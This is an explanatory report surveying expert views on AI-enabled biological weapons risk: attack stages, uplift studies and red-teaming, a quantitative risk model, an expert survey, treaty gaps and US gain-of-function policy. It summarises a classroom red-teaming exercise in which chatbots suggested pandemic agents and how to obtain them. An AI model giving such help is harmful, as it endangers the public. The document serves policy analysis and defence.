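# How biosecurity experts think society should respond to AI-enabled biological misuse

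## What has to be decided, and who is advising

Biosecurity is the work of preventing people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents, such as viruses, bacteria and toxins, deliberately or without authorisation. Biosafety is the work of preventing accidental exposures and escapes in legitimate laboratories. AI now affects both. Systems that answer scientific questions, design proteins and plan experiments help researchers develop drugs and vaccines, but some of that help would also be useful to someone trying to start an epidemic. Most experts in the field accept that AI adds some risk, but they disagree about how much, how soon, and whether the burden of reducing it should fall on scientists, AI companies, or the people who use AI tools and order DNA.

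### From an idea to a weapon

An attacker has to get through a series of steps, and analysts cut the series up in different ways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the danger levels that AI companies set for their models, works from five stages that OpenAI uses, running from ideation to release. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), an argument about how EU law should treat one protein model, counts seven and begins with the intention to attack. For choosing policy, a rough outline is enough:

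1. Knowledge: learning which agents could do harm and what making one would take.
2. Design: settling on an agent or, much harder, altering one so that it behaves differently.
3. Materials: getting hold of the agent, or of synthetic DNA to build it from, along with equipment.
4. Laboratory work: producing the agent in a usable form and checking that it works.
5. Release: delivering it to people, animals or crops.

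An attempt fails if any stage fails, so a safeguard can be worth having even if it covers only some of the stages. For the same reason, an AI system that makes one stage much easier may change little if another stage still stops nearly everyone.

AI helps most near the top of this list and less further down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose systems can give detailed instructions, simplify technical procedures and troubleshoot laboratory errors, and novices find relevant information faster with them than by searching the internet. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that AI mainly improves digital tasks and that hands-on laboratory work remains a substantial barrier. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then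 worked in the laboratory, though researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

The history of failed weapons programmes explains why laboratory work gets so much attention. Sandbrink (2023) describes several in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, although a virologist with a doctorate led the work. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a food microbiologist who tried to learn the subject on the job. Iraq's state programme owned equipment that its staff probably lacked the expertise to use. These groups often lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that written protocols leave out, such as manual skill and familiarity with the quirks of a particular set-up. Sandbrink thought that an AI assistant able to troubleshoot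 might have enabled some of these efforts to succeed, but left open whether instruction in words can pass on enough skill to someone with little laboratory experience, a question experts still debate.

Automation could make the question less important. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system that joins language models to a two-armed robot and performs routine cell culture about as well as people do by hand. Routine cell culture is far from building a weapon, but an attacker no longer needs manual skill for any task a robot takes over. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* is less reassuring than Chan and colleagues about the physical stages even now. It says access to ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps it lists, including building and weaponisation, though it describes that judgement as subjective.

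### Two kinds of AI model

A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, can answer questions, plan work and use tools across almost any subject. A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Sandbrink's 2023 paper popularised the distinction, using the terms "large language models" and "biological design tools", and tied each to a different danger. General-purpose models could let more people attempt harm by making existing knowledge easier to find and use. Biological models could increase the worst harm a skilled group could do, because they might help design biological agents more dangerous than anything in nature.

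The worry about general-purpose models rests on the observation, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits to the writer Holden Karnofsky, that few people, if any, both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. If that is right, their scarcity has protected everyone, and an AI system that teaches the skill removes some of that protection. How much it removes depends on the system's uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with it than with the other resources available.

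The two kinds of model also call for different controls. In 2023 a handful of well-funded companies trained the leading general-purpose models and mostly offered them only through their own websites, where a company can refuse a request or close an account. Academic groups and firms around the world build the biological models, and many let anyone download them. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers can also train a chatbot to recognise and decline a dangerous request, but a model that only takes in and produces genetic sequences has no representation of its user's intent on which to base a refusal.

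Sandbrink expected the distinction to blur as developers combined the tools, which they have since done. AI agents, which are general-purpose models set up to carry out multi-step tasks, can now operate biological software for their users. One agent, CRISPR-GPT, plans gene-editing experiments, and junior researchers have carried out its plans successfully. Chan and colleagues also report that Claude, working autonomously, designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. The legal categories may also overlap. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3, a protein model, already meets the EU's definition of general-purpose AI.

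The old distinction between chatbots and design tools still helps policymakers ask who gains from a given tool and what they gain, but it is a poor basis for drafting rules. A regulation that requires separate tests for each can miss what the two do together, so Chan and colleagues want evaluators to test the agent and its tools in combination.

### Who might attempt it

Chan and colleagues write that AI gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, but that their lack of expertise still limits them. An organised group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills, money and premises. Insiders, who already work in a laboratory or company with legitimate access, are a problem for nearly every safeguard because they have passed the identity checks and may need no help from a model. States already have substantial capabilities, so AI may add less in relative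 terms, but even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with a state's specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

The US State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025) assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It raises concerns about Iran and China without making the same finding, and it judges that China is probably capable of using publicly available AI tools for work with weapons applications. These are one government's assessments, and the public version includes only part of the evidence behind them. If they are even roughly right, some of the most capable potential users of AI for biological weapons will not need an account with an American company.

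This is why Sandbrink matched measures to actors. Limits on who can use a model are suited to stopping opportunists with modest skills, who probably can't get around them. Sophisticated groups can get around them, or have colleagues who can. Intelligence and police work are more promising against these groups, because repeated rounds of design and testing leave traces that investigators can find. States need a reason not to want biological weapons. Historically they have had one, because the weapons were unpredictable and likely to harm the side using them. The United States never put the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s into its war plans, partly because it feared infecting its own troops. Sandbrink worried that better biological design could produce agents predictable enough to weaken states' reason not to want them.

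Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, expressed similar priorities to The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, in late 2024. He worried more about a clandestine state programme that already employed trained scientists, and about well-meaning researchers, than about an untrained terrorist with a chatbot. If a model proposed a dangerous new virus, a well-meaning researcher might build it to test the prediction. Safeguards against malicious users would not stop that researcher.

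The risk of a biological attack depends on what people believe about biological weapons as well as on their ability to make them. According to Sandbrink, al-Qaeda began to pursue anthrax seriously only after American officials had talked publicly about the danger of bioterrorism. A widespread impression that AI has made biological weapons easy to make could prompt more attempts, even if it is wrong. Biosecurity experts therefore have to warn governments without advertising the idea, and some say less in public than they know for that reason.

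### What international law already bans

The main treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page kept by the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 member states. Under the treaty text that UNODA reproduces, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin unless its kind and amount fit a peaceful use, such as disease prevention or protection. They also promise not to help anyone else do these things, and to take whatever measures are necessary to prevent them on their own territory. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", including any designed by AI.

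Whether the treaty allows biological work depends on its purpose, which is hard to inspect because vaccine research and weapons research use the same equipment and often the same experiments. The treaty has no formal verification system, so no inspectors visit laboratories to check that members comply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, says one reason such a system is difficult to build is that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons.

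Members file annual declarations about their laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks in place of inspections. The treaty had 186 members in 2024, and the State Department reports that just over 110 of them filed that year. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia holds a veto there and is one of the two countries that Washington accuses outright of cheating.

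Governments are trying to fix this. A working group set up in 2022 has a mandate to propose measures on compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones (mandate text held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, 2026). According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by September 2026 the group had five negotiating days left and its members were still deeply divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. Its recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. Anyone recommending a response to AI misuse should assume for now that the treaty provides a strong norm and a duty to pass domestic laws, but no means of catching a state that violates it.

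### Who counts as an expert

People from several professions give advice on biosecurity. Virologists know how often experiments fail, and much of the burden of new limits on research would fall on them. Public health researchers such as Inglesby tend to think about epidemics of every origin, so they see more benefit in measures that would also help against a natural outbreak. Arms control scholars have spent their careers studying states and treaties. Former officials may have seen intelligence that they can't publish, so their warnings are worth hearing but hard to check. Jennifer Ewbank, once a deputy director of the CIA, has called AI-assisted biological weapons "a real and genuine threat". Staff of AI companies and AI safety institutes see test results that outsiders don't, but the company staff work for firms that sell the models under discussion.

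Funding can also shape the field, more by influencing which questions researchers study than by pressing them toward particular answers. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, and Sandbrink disclosed that it funded the doctoral research behind the 2023 paper. Two ideas that frame much of this debate therefore come from people connected to a single funder. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but a reader who keeps encountering these ideas should not count each repetition as independent support.

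Biosecurity experts don't all agree about AI. 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* collects anonymous answers from more than a dozen of them. One expected AI to accelerate biological risk and saw no great tools yet for managing it. Another replied that every new technology gets too much hype and said, "We're in the hype part of that cycle now." 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, ranks catastrophic pandemics among the world's most pressing problems, so its sample may lean towards concern, but the answers still diverge. When two experts contradict each other, it often helps to ask which actor each has in mind, because someone thinking about a lone novice and someone thinking about a state laboratory can both be right about AI and still recommend different things.

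### The choices

Proposed responses fall into three groups. The first is restraint in research, which means limiting which experiments scientists perform, fund or publish. Gain-of-function research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property, and the dispute centres on experiments that make pathogens more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. This research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used for good or harm. Restraint applies to laboratories that follow rules, so it covers Inglesby's curious scientist but not a secret weapons programme.

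Rules for AI developers and access apply to the AI tools themselves. Governments can require companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, or to run safety classifiers, which are programs that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. They can also discourage open-weight release, which lets anyone download, run and modify a model. Under trusted access, a developer gives advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These measures depend on someone keeping control of the model, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

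Monitoring is based on the assumption that some dangerous knowledge will spread anyway. AI companies can watch how people use their systems. DNA suppliers can check orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping (synthesis screening). Health agencies can look for outbreaks early. Screening does little to stop an insider who already has the agent. Outbreak detection works no matter who the attacker was, but only after people have begun to fall ill.

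Hardly any experts propose relying on a single family of measures. In the same 2024 interview, Inglesby praised special review of experiments that make viruses more lethal or transmissible, called for testing chatbots before release, and wanted rules for turning digital designs into living organisms. Sandbrink combined controlled access with mandatory DNA screening and better intelligence. Chan and colleagues argue for layers of defence and consider access control the most consequential safeguard for biological models.

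Experts mainly disagree about which measures deserve scarce money and political effort, how much delay legitimate scientists should tolerate, and whether to act before more evidence is available. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that waiting for more evidence was not a viable strategy for general-purpose models, because their capabilities were advancing quickly and a developer could not withdraw a model after releasing it openly. An expert who thinks the field is currently overhyped could reasonably answer that restrictions on research and software also have drawbacks, which begin immediately.

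## Judging how much risk AI adds

Whether to act now or wait depends largely on how much risk AI adds. A government that thinks chatbots offer an attacker little more than a search engine does has no reason to slow medical research or make companies restrict useful tools. If it thinks they could teach thousands of science graduates to make a virus, it can justify a good deal of such disruption. Biological attacks have been too rare for researchers to learn much about this risk from past cases, so they measure what AI models can do, and what people can do with them, and try to work out what the results mean for the chance of an attack.

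The evidence comes in four main kinds, listed from weakest to strongest. In knowledge tests, a model answers questions on its own. In red-teaming, people probe a model to see what dangerous help it will give. In planning studies, people write a plan or a laboratory protocol, some with AI and some without, and judges compare the results. In laboratory trials, people do the physical work. These trials come closest to what an attacker would face, but they are slow and expensive, and the models used are usually out of date by publication.

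### What the models know

The best-known knowledge test is the *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Donoughe and colleagues, 2025), a set of 322 questions, developed with dozens of virologists, about what goes wrong in experiments and how to fix it. The questions are meant to cover what virologists learn at the bench and rarely find in textbooks. Virologists who could search the internet scored 22% on average on questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 44% and beat 94% of the virologists. Newer models have scored higher. The result weakens the idea that chatbots lack practical know-how, at least the kind that people can put into words.

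Models outperform experts on some troubleshooting tests but not others. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models had surpassed PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.3 Codex model scored below the expert baseline of 54% on ProtocolQA, which also tests troubleshooting. Tests with similar names use different questions and different experts, so a single score is weak evidence.

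A model's score also doesn't measure how much of its knowledge reaches the user. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so some of them evidently had a better answer available than the one they gave.

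### Red-teaming and planning studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Esvelt and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom red-teaming exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested possible pandemic agents and outlined how someone might obtain one. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how far the students would have got with a search engine, and nobody tested whether the advice would have worked.

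Planning studies compare people who have access to AI with people who don't. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, 36 people played attackers and wrote plans, which judges scored on a nine-point scale. Teams of three with only the internet averaged about 3.5, which the scale labels "problematic". Teams with one AI model scored slightly lower and teams with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used ordinary public models, which refused some of their questions, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

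OpenAI avoided that problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and some in each group could also use the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model improved the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by only 0.25, though those gains weren't statistically significant either.

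Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how quickly opinion changed. In December 2024, a review by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and several companies concluded that current language models and biological tools posed no immediate risk. Its evidence included OpenAI's red-teaming. By April 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the level it calls "high risk", at which they could substantially increase the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks.

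Later planning studies support the warning, at least for trained people. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model, that PhD-level biologists using the model did about twice as well on a written virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In another trial, described in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those without it 37%, a statistically significant difference, but the judges did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

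These are small studies in which a company tested its own product with its own marking scheme. They are still enough to show that the 2024 finding that AI makes no measurable difference to planning no longer holds. They don't show that AI can get someone to a workable plan, and they involve no laboratory work.

### What happened in the laboratory

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in early 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted five laboratory tasks that used harmless materials and together simulated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers wanted to know how many would complete the core tasks.

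Only four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (about 7%) succeeded. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

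People on both sides cite this trial, and both can overstate its results. Mid-2025 models clearly did not give novices the skills of virologists over a summer. But the range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so the trial does not show that AI made no difference. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Participants also lost time to the models' wrong answers, and many lacked the basic skills to use the correct ones. In a smaller trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. It also found a slight advantage for AI that could easily have been chance.

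The trial's age is a more serious limitation. Anthropic alone has since released Claude Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview and, in June 2026, Mythos 5. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the result is out of date, though it hasn't been shown to be wrong. For policymakers today, the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 and a reason to doubt that high test scores translate directly into laboratory skill, but it doesn't measure current models.

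### Turning test results into a risk estimate

If a future trial found a large effect, a government would need to know how many more attacks to expect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research nonprofit GovAI, tries to estimate this with a model simple enough to check by hand. The model covers only one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

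The model multiplies six inputs:

1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police
4. the share of those who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
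6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for three groups of people. Arrows in the table mark the inputs that change in a scenario where AI has become good at coaching people in the laboratory and at planning. In that scenario, AI would raise science graduates' success rate by ten percentage points in a trial like Hong and colleagues', and judges would rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

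| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |

(Righetti's own tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals only work if it is the share who get through.)

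In the model, 20% of the 150,000 PhD biologists, or 30,000 people, could make the virus without help from AI, and 67% of those, about 20,000, could also complete the remaining steps. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, that is 0.006 attempts a year, or about one every 165 years. Adding the other two groups brings the chance of an attempt to just under 1% a year. Righetti puts the chance that a release starts an epidemic at 20%, which gives roughly a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year. The average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people.

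Multiplying the inputs together would give about 4,000 deaths a year. The published figure is 2,000 because it is the median of 100,000 simulations that vary the inputs within their ranges, and a few very large epidemics raise an average far more than a median. The 90% range is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year.

In the AI scenario, the number of people able to make and use a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and estimated deaths rise by 12,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers belong to groups that are assumed in the model to be less likely to try. The extra deaths come to about $100 billion a year at the value the US government places on a life when it assesses regulations, which is OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If AI or another technology also helped people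 find more dangerous viruses, the estimate would reach 52,000 deaths a year.

Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty to two inputs that have nothing to do with AI: how many PhD biologists would want to cause an epidemic, and how bad the worst epidemics could be. On the central figures in the table, PhD biologists account for about three-quarters of expected attempts today. If the true rate among them is 3 in a million instead of 0.3, today's risk is nearly eight times higher, and no test of a chatbot could reveal it. The severity estimate depends heavily on how very rare disasters are treated. Most of the historical estimates that Righetti compares average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out events that kill more than 100 million people reduces the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

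Part of the increase in the AI scenario also comes from Righetti's assumption that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI improved their chances. That is plausible, but no experiment has measured it. Without this assumption, the scenario's annual risk falls by about 40%.

Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed Righetti's analysis and made their own estimates. In their median estimates, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000. They made these estimates while reviewing the analysis, so their rough agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

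The total leaves out states and larger organisations, so Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI systems. It also leaves out any safeguards added in response, which would lower it. A recommendation shouldn't depend on whether the answer is 8,000 or 14,000 deaths. The model is more useful for showing what would have to be true for the risk to be large. According to Righetti, if science graduates' laboratory success rate rose to 10% and nothing else changed, the estimate would stay below 10,000 deaths a year because the other obstacles would remain. Hong and colleagues, including Righetti, found no sign that mid-2025 models had reached the ten-point threshold.

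### Does hands-on skill still stop most people?

Experts who play down the risk usually point to tacit knowledge. Righetti interviewed several who drew on their experience of training people. New students can need months to carry out a protocol, even with a supervisor beside them. A novice working alone and in secret may not be able to tell whether a failure came from a bad batch or a bad method.

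Other specialists think this argument relies on old evidence. Many of the best-known failures date from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, suppliers have introduced kits that simplify once-delicate steps, and training videos and courses have multiplied. Some people also learn much faster than others, and an attack would need only one quick learner. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that fairly common laboratory skills would be enough to produce some known viruses. In 2024, 12 experts questioned by a think tank estimated that novices would have at most a 5% chance of success and highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance.

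The risk also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimated from past terrorist plots, using dieting and gym membership as a check, that about half of those still trying give up each time the required effort doubles. Of the people who would put in one month, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. Biosecurity experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study put a science graduate's chance of making the virus at 0.8% after three months of work and 7% after twelve. So most novices would quit well before they became competent. An AI system would add a lot of risk if it cut a year of learning to three months, and much less if it only made the year more comfortable.

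Many of Righetti's interviewees considered the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as getting hold of materials, significantly easier to overcome than those inside it, such as a lack of skill. They were judging current controls, which governments can tighten more easily than they can make the biology harder.

### The people nobody has tested

Other experts think the focus on novices is a mistake. In OpenAI's 2024 study, AI helped trained biologists more than students, and in Anthropic's recent trials it clearly helped people with doctorates. Someone who knows the field can ask better questions, notice wrong answers, and carry out good advice. Yet no published controlled trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. Researchers have concentrated on novices partly because there are so many of them and experts are expensive to recruit.

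If experienced people reach a dangerous level first, a study of novices will detect the danger late, which makes the existing trials less reassuring. In Righetti's AI scenario, the PhD biologists' success rate rises from 20% to 40%, but this is a guess because there was no trial to base it on.

This can raise the estimate for known viruses only so far, because PhD biologists already succeed a fifth of the time in the model, so AI could multiply their success by five at most. On the central figures, that would raise the total risk about fourfold, compared with sevenfold when AI helps everyone to the degree shown in the table. The larger worry about experts is that AI could help them make something worse than a known virus. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that a Stanford team used AI to design a synthetic virus not found in nature. These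 were skilled scientists doing legitimate work in a good laboratory, so the result provides little evidence about terrorists, but it shows that testing only beginners misses part of what AI can do.

Reports of how people actually use AI provide another kind of evidence. Bettelheim and Owens also report that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which its models might have supported weapons development, though the company did not consider them evidence of an imminent threat. Such reports show that capable people want help from AI, but not how much further that help would have taken them.

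### Scientists who think current measures are enough

A fair number of scientists consider existing measures sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), the Japanese edition of Jessica Hamzelou's September article "The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech". But the article describes the safeguards as an imperfect game of cat and mouse. It also reports that a drug-discovery system produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when researchers ran it in reverse. The output was a list of chemicals, not pathogens, and turning such a list into a weapon would take much more work.

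The evidence gives the sceptics some support. The best laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, and Righetti considers today's risk from lone attackers much lower than other public health priorities. But that assessment applies to a world where AI isn't yet good at guiding people through laboratory work. AI companies have also built refusals and restrictions into their models, and Anthropic's latest models limit biological questions that people could misuse. A scientist can think these measures are adequate and still accept that an unrestricted model would be dangerous. It therefore matters whether an apparent sceptic doubts the capability or trusts the safeguards, because someone who trusts the safeguards has a reason to oppose removing them.

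### The survey of national security specialists

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey that newspapers and advocates now cite as evidence of expert agreement. The survey collected answers between April and July from 111 people, most of them current or former US government staff. Its widely quoted result is that 70% think AI meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development or will do so within two to three years.

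The 70% figure comes from the 25 of 111 respondents who answered the optional questions on chemical and biological weapons. Most of them were specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The figure represents about 17 people and combines the 33% who think AI already increases the risk meaningfully with the 37% who expect it to within two to three years. Another 12% think AI is unlikely ever to do so.

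People citing the result have tended to overstate it. Bettelheim and Owens attribute the 70% to a survey of more than 100 experts without mentioning the smaller group. At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said the full 70% believed that AI already raises the risk (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Anyone quoting the figure in a policy paper should give the number of respondents and the split.

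In the same group, 52% thought AI favours attackers over defenders in biological and chemical weapons, 12% thought it favours defenders, and 24% expected a rough balance. When asked which single use of AI would do most to reduce the threat, 36% chose early warning of new pathogens, 20% chose checking DNA orders, and 20% chose speeding up medical treatments. In written comments, most accepted that AI can design pathogens, but they disagreed about how much that matters when someone still has to grow, store and spread them. They also disagreed about whether to worry more about small groups or states.

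The sample was probably unrepresentative as well as small. IST invited about 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, so people who already considered AI important were probably more likely to take part. All the participants were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of American specialists, the true share could be anywhere from about half to about 85%.

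A survey like this can show what a group of people close to government believes, which helps in judging what officials might support, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is. "Meaningfully" could mean a small increase or a tenfold one, and respondents had no more evidence from laboratory trials than anyone else.

At the launch, Hopkins said that, in her experience, people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience agree much less about the danger than these respondents did. Of the inputs to the GovAI model, biologists know more about the laboratory success rate, and security specialists know more about how many capable people want to cause an epidemic, which is among the most uncertain inputs.

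## Deciding whether to restrict dangerous research

Biologists and security specialists also disagree about whether scientists should do certain experiments. The debate predates modern AI and mostly concerns gain-of-function work on pathogens. Restraint acts earlier than any other response, because a result that nobody produces can't escape from a laboratory, appear in a journal or become training data for an AI model. But society also loses whatever good the result would have done.

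### From voluntary norms to a legal ban

The options run from agreements among scientists to criminal law.

| Option | What it covers | Who enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norms | Experiments that researchers agree to avoid | Colleagues, through reputation | Anyone can ignore them |
| Limits on publication | Methods and data from finished work | Journals, universities, sometimes export officials | The result already exists |
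| Review before funding | Proposals that look risky | The funding agency or a separate review body | Reviewers must foresee the risk |
| Funding pause | A whole class of experiments, for a time | Funding agencies | Useful projects stop too, and private money can continue |
| Legal ban | All such work in a country, whoever pays | Regulators, police and courts | Secret programmes and other countries |

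A permanent ban on government funding, which the United States adopted in 2026, falls between the last two rows. Unlike a pause, it is meant to last, but privately funded laboratories can still legally do the work.

### What earlier attempts achieved

The usual model for voluntary restraint is a 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, then a new way of joining genetic material from different organisms. They had already paused some experiments and agreed to resume most of them under containment that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, soon issued guidelines for the laboratories it supports. Those guidelines are still in force, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a replacement. Asilomar worked partly because the field was small and its main funder was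 willing to make good behaviour a condition of grants.

In 2011, debate turned to whether journals should publish two studies of H5N1 bird flu. Two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, had made laboratory versions of the virus that could pass between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, but changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before his was published. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused this kind of work. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed about a year later, shortly before the US government issued new rules.

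Limits on publication are weak when they come this late. The experiments were complete, many people had read the drafts, and nobody had a system for sending the sensitive details only to scientists who needed them. An editor who wants to prevent harm has to hear about a project well before the researchers write it up.

In October 2014, after several accidents in its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and added extra review for such grants, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

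The funder's own staff decided what the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes emails the group obtained about a 2016 proposal for coronavirus work in Wuhan. By the group's account, members of an NIH committee quietly debated whether the project needed closer scrutiny, relied on assumptions and let it through. The group has a side in the argument over COVID-19's origin, so its reading of the emails may be uncharitable. But critics understandably dislike a system in which an agency that wants to fund good science also decides which science is too dangerous.

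A new review policy followed in May 2024. It covered more experiments than the old rules but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Even people who worried about red tape were fairly content. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that the policy left her "cautiously optimistic". The policy had little time to operate before President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025.

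### Where US policy stands in late 2026

Trump's executive order told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order's list of worrying outcomes resembled the list in earlier dual-use rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, had argued for tighter control for years and cautiously supported the order in a summary by the school. Other researchers thought the order's wording would cover low-risk studies.

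The White House missed its own September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly reviewed drafts for NIH, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out in July 2026.

The document that the United States Government (2026) issued, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, bans federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

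- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts it infects
- making hosts more susceptible
- recreating an extinct agent

Older rules relied on lists of particular pathogens, but this one can apply to any.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that might lead to one of these outcomes. The government can still fund it after a review, which works like this:

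1. The lead scientist decides whether a proposal falls into either category and attests to the decision in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the university assess the risks and benefits and plan changes that would keep the experiment from crossing the line.
3. A single national review body studies the plan and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
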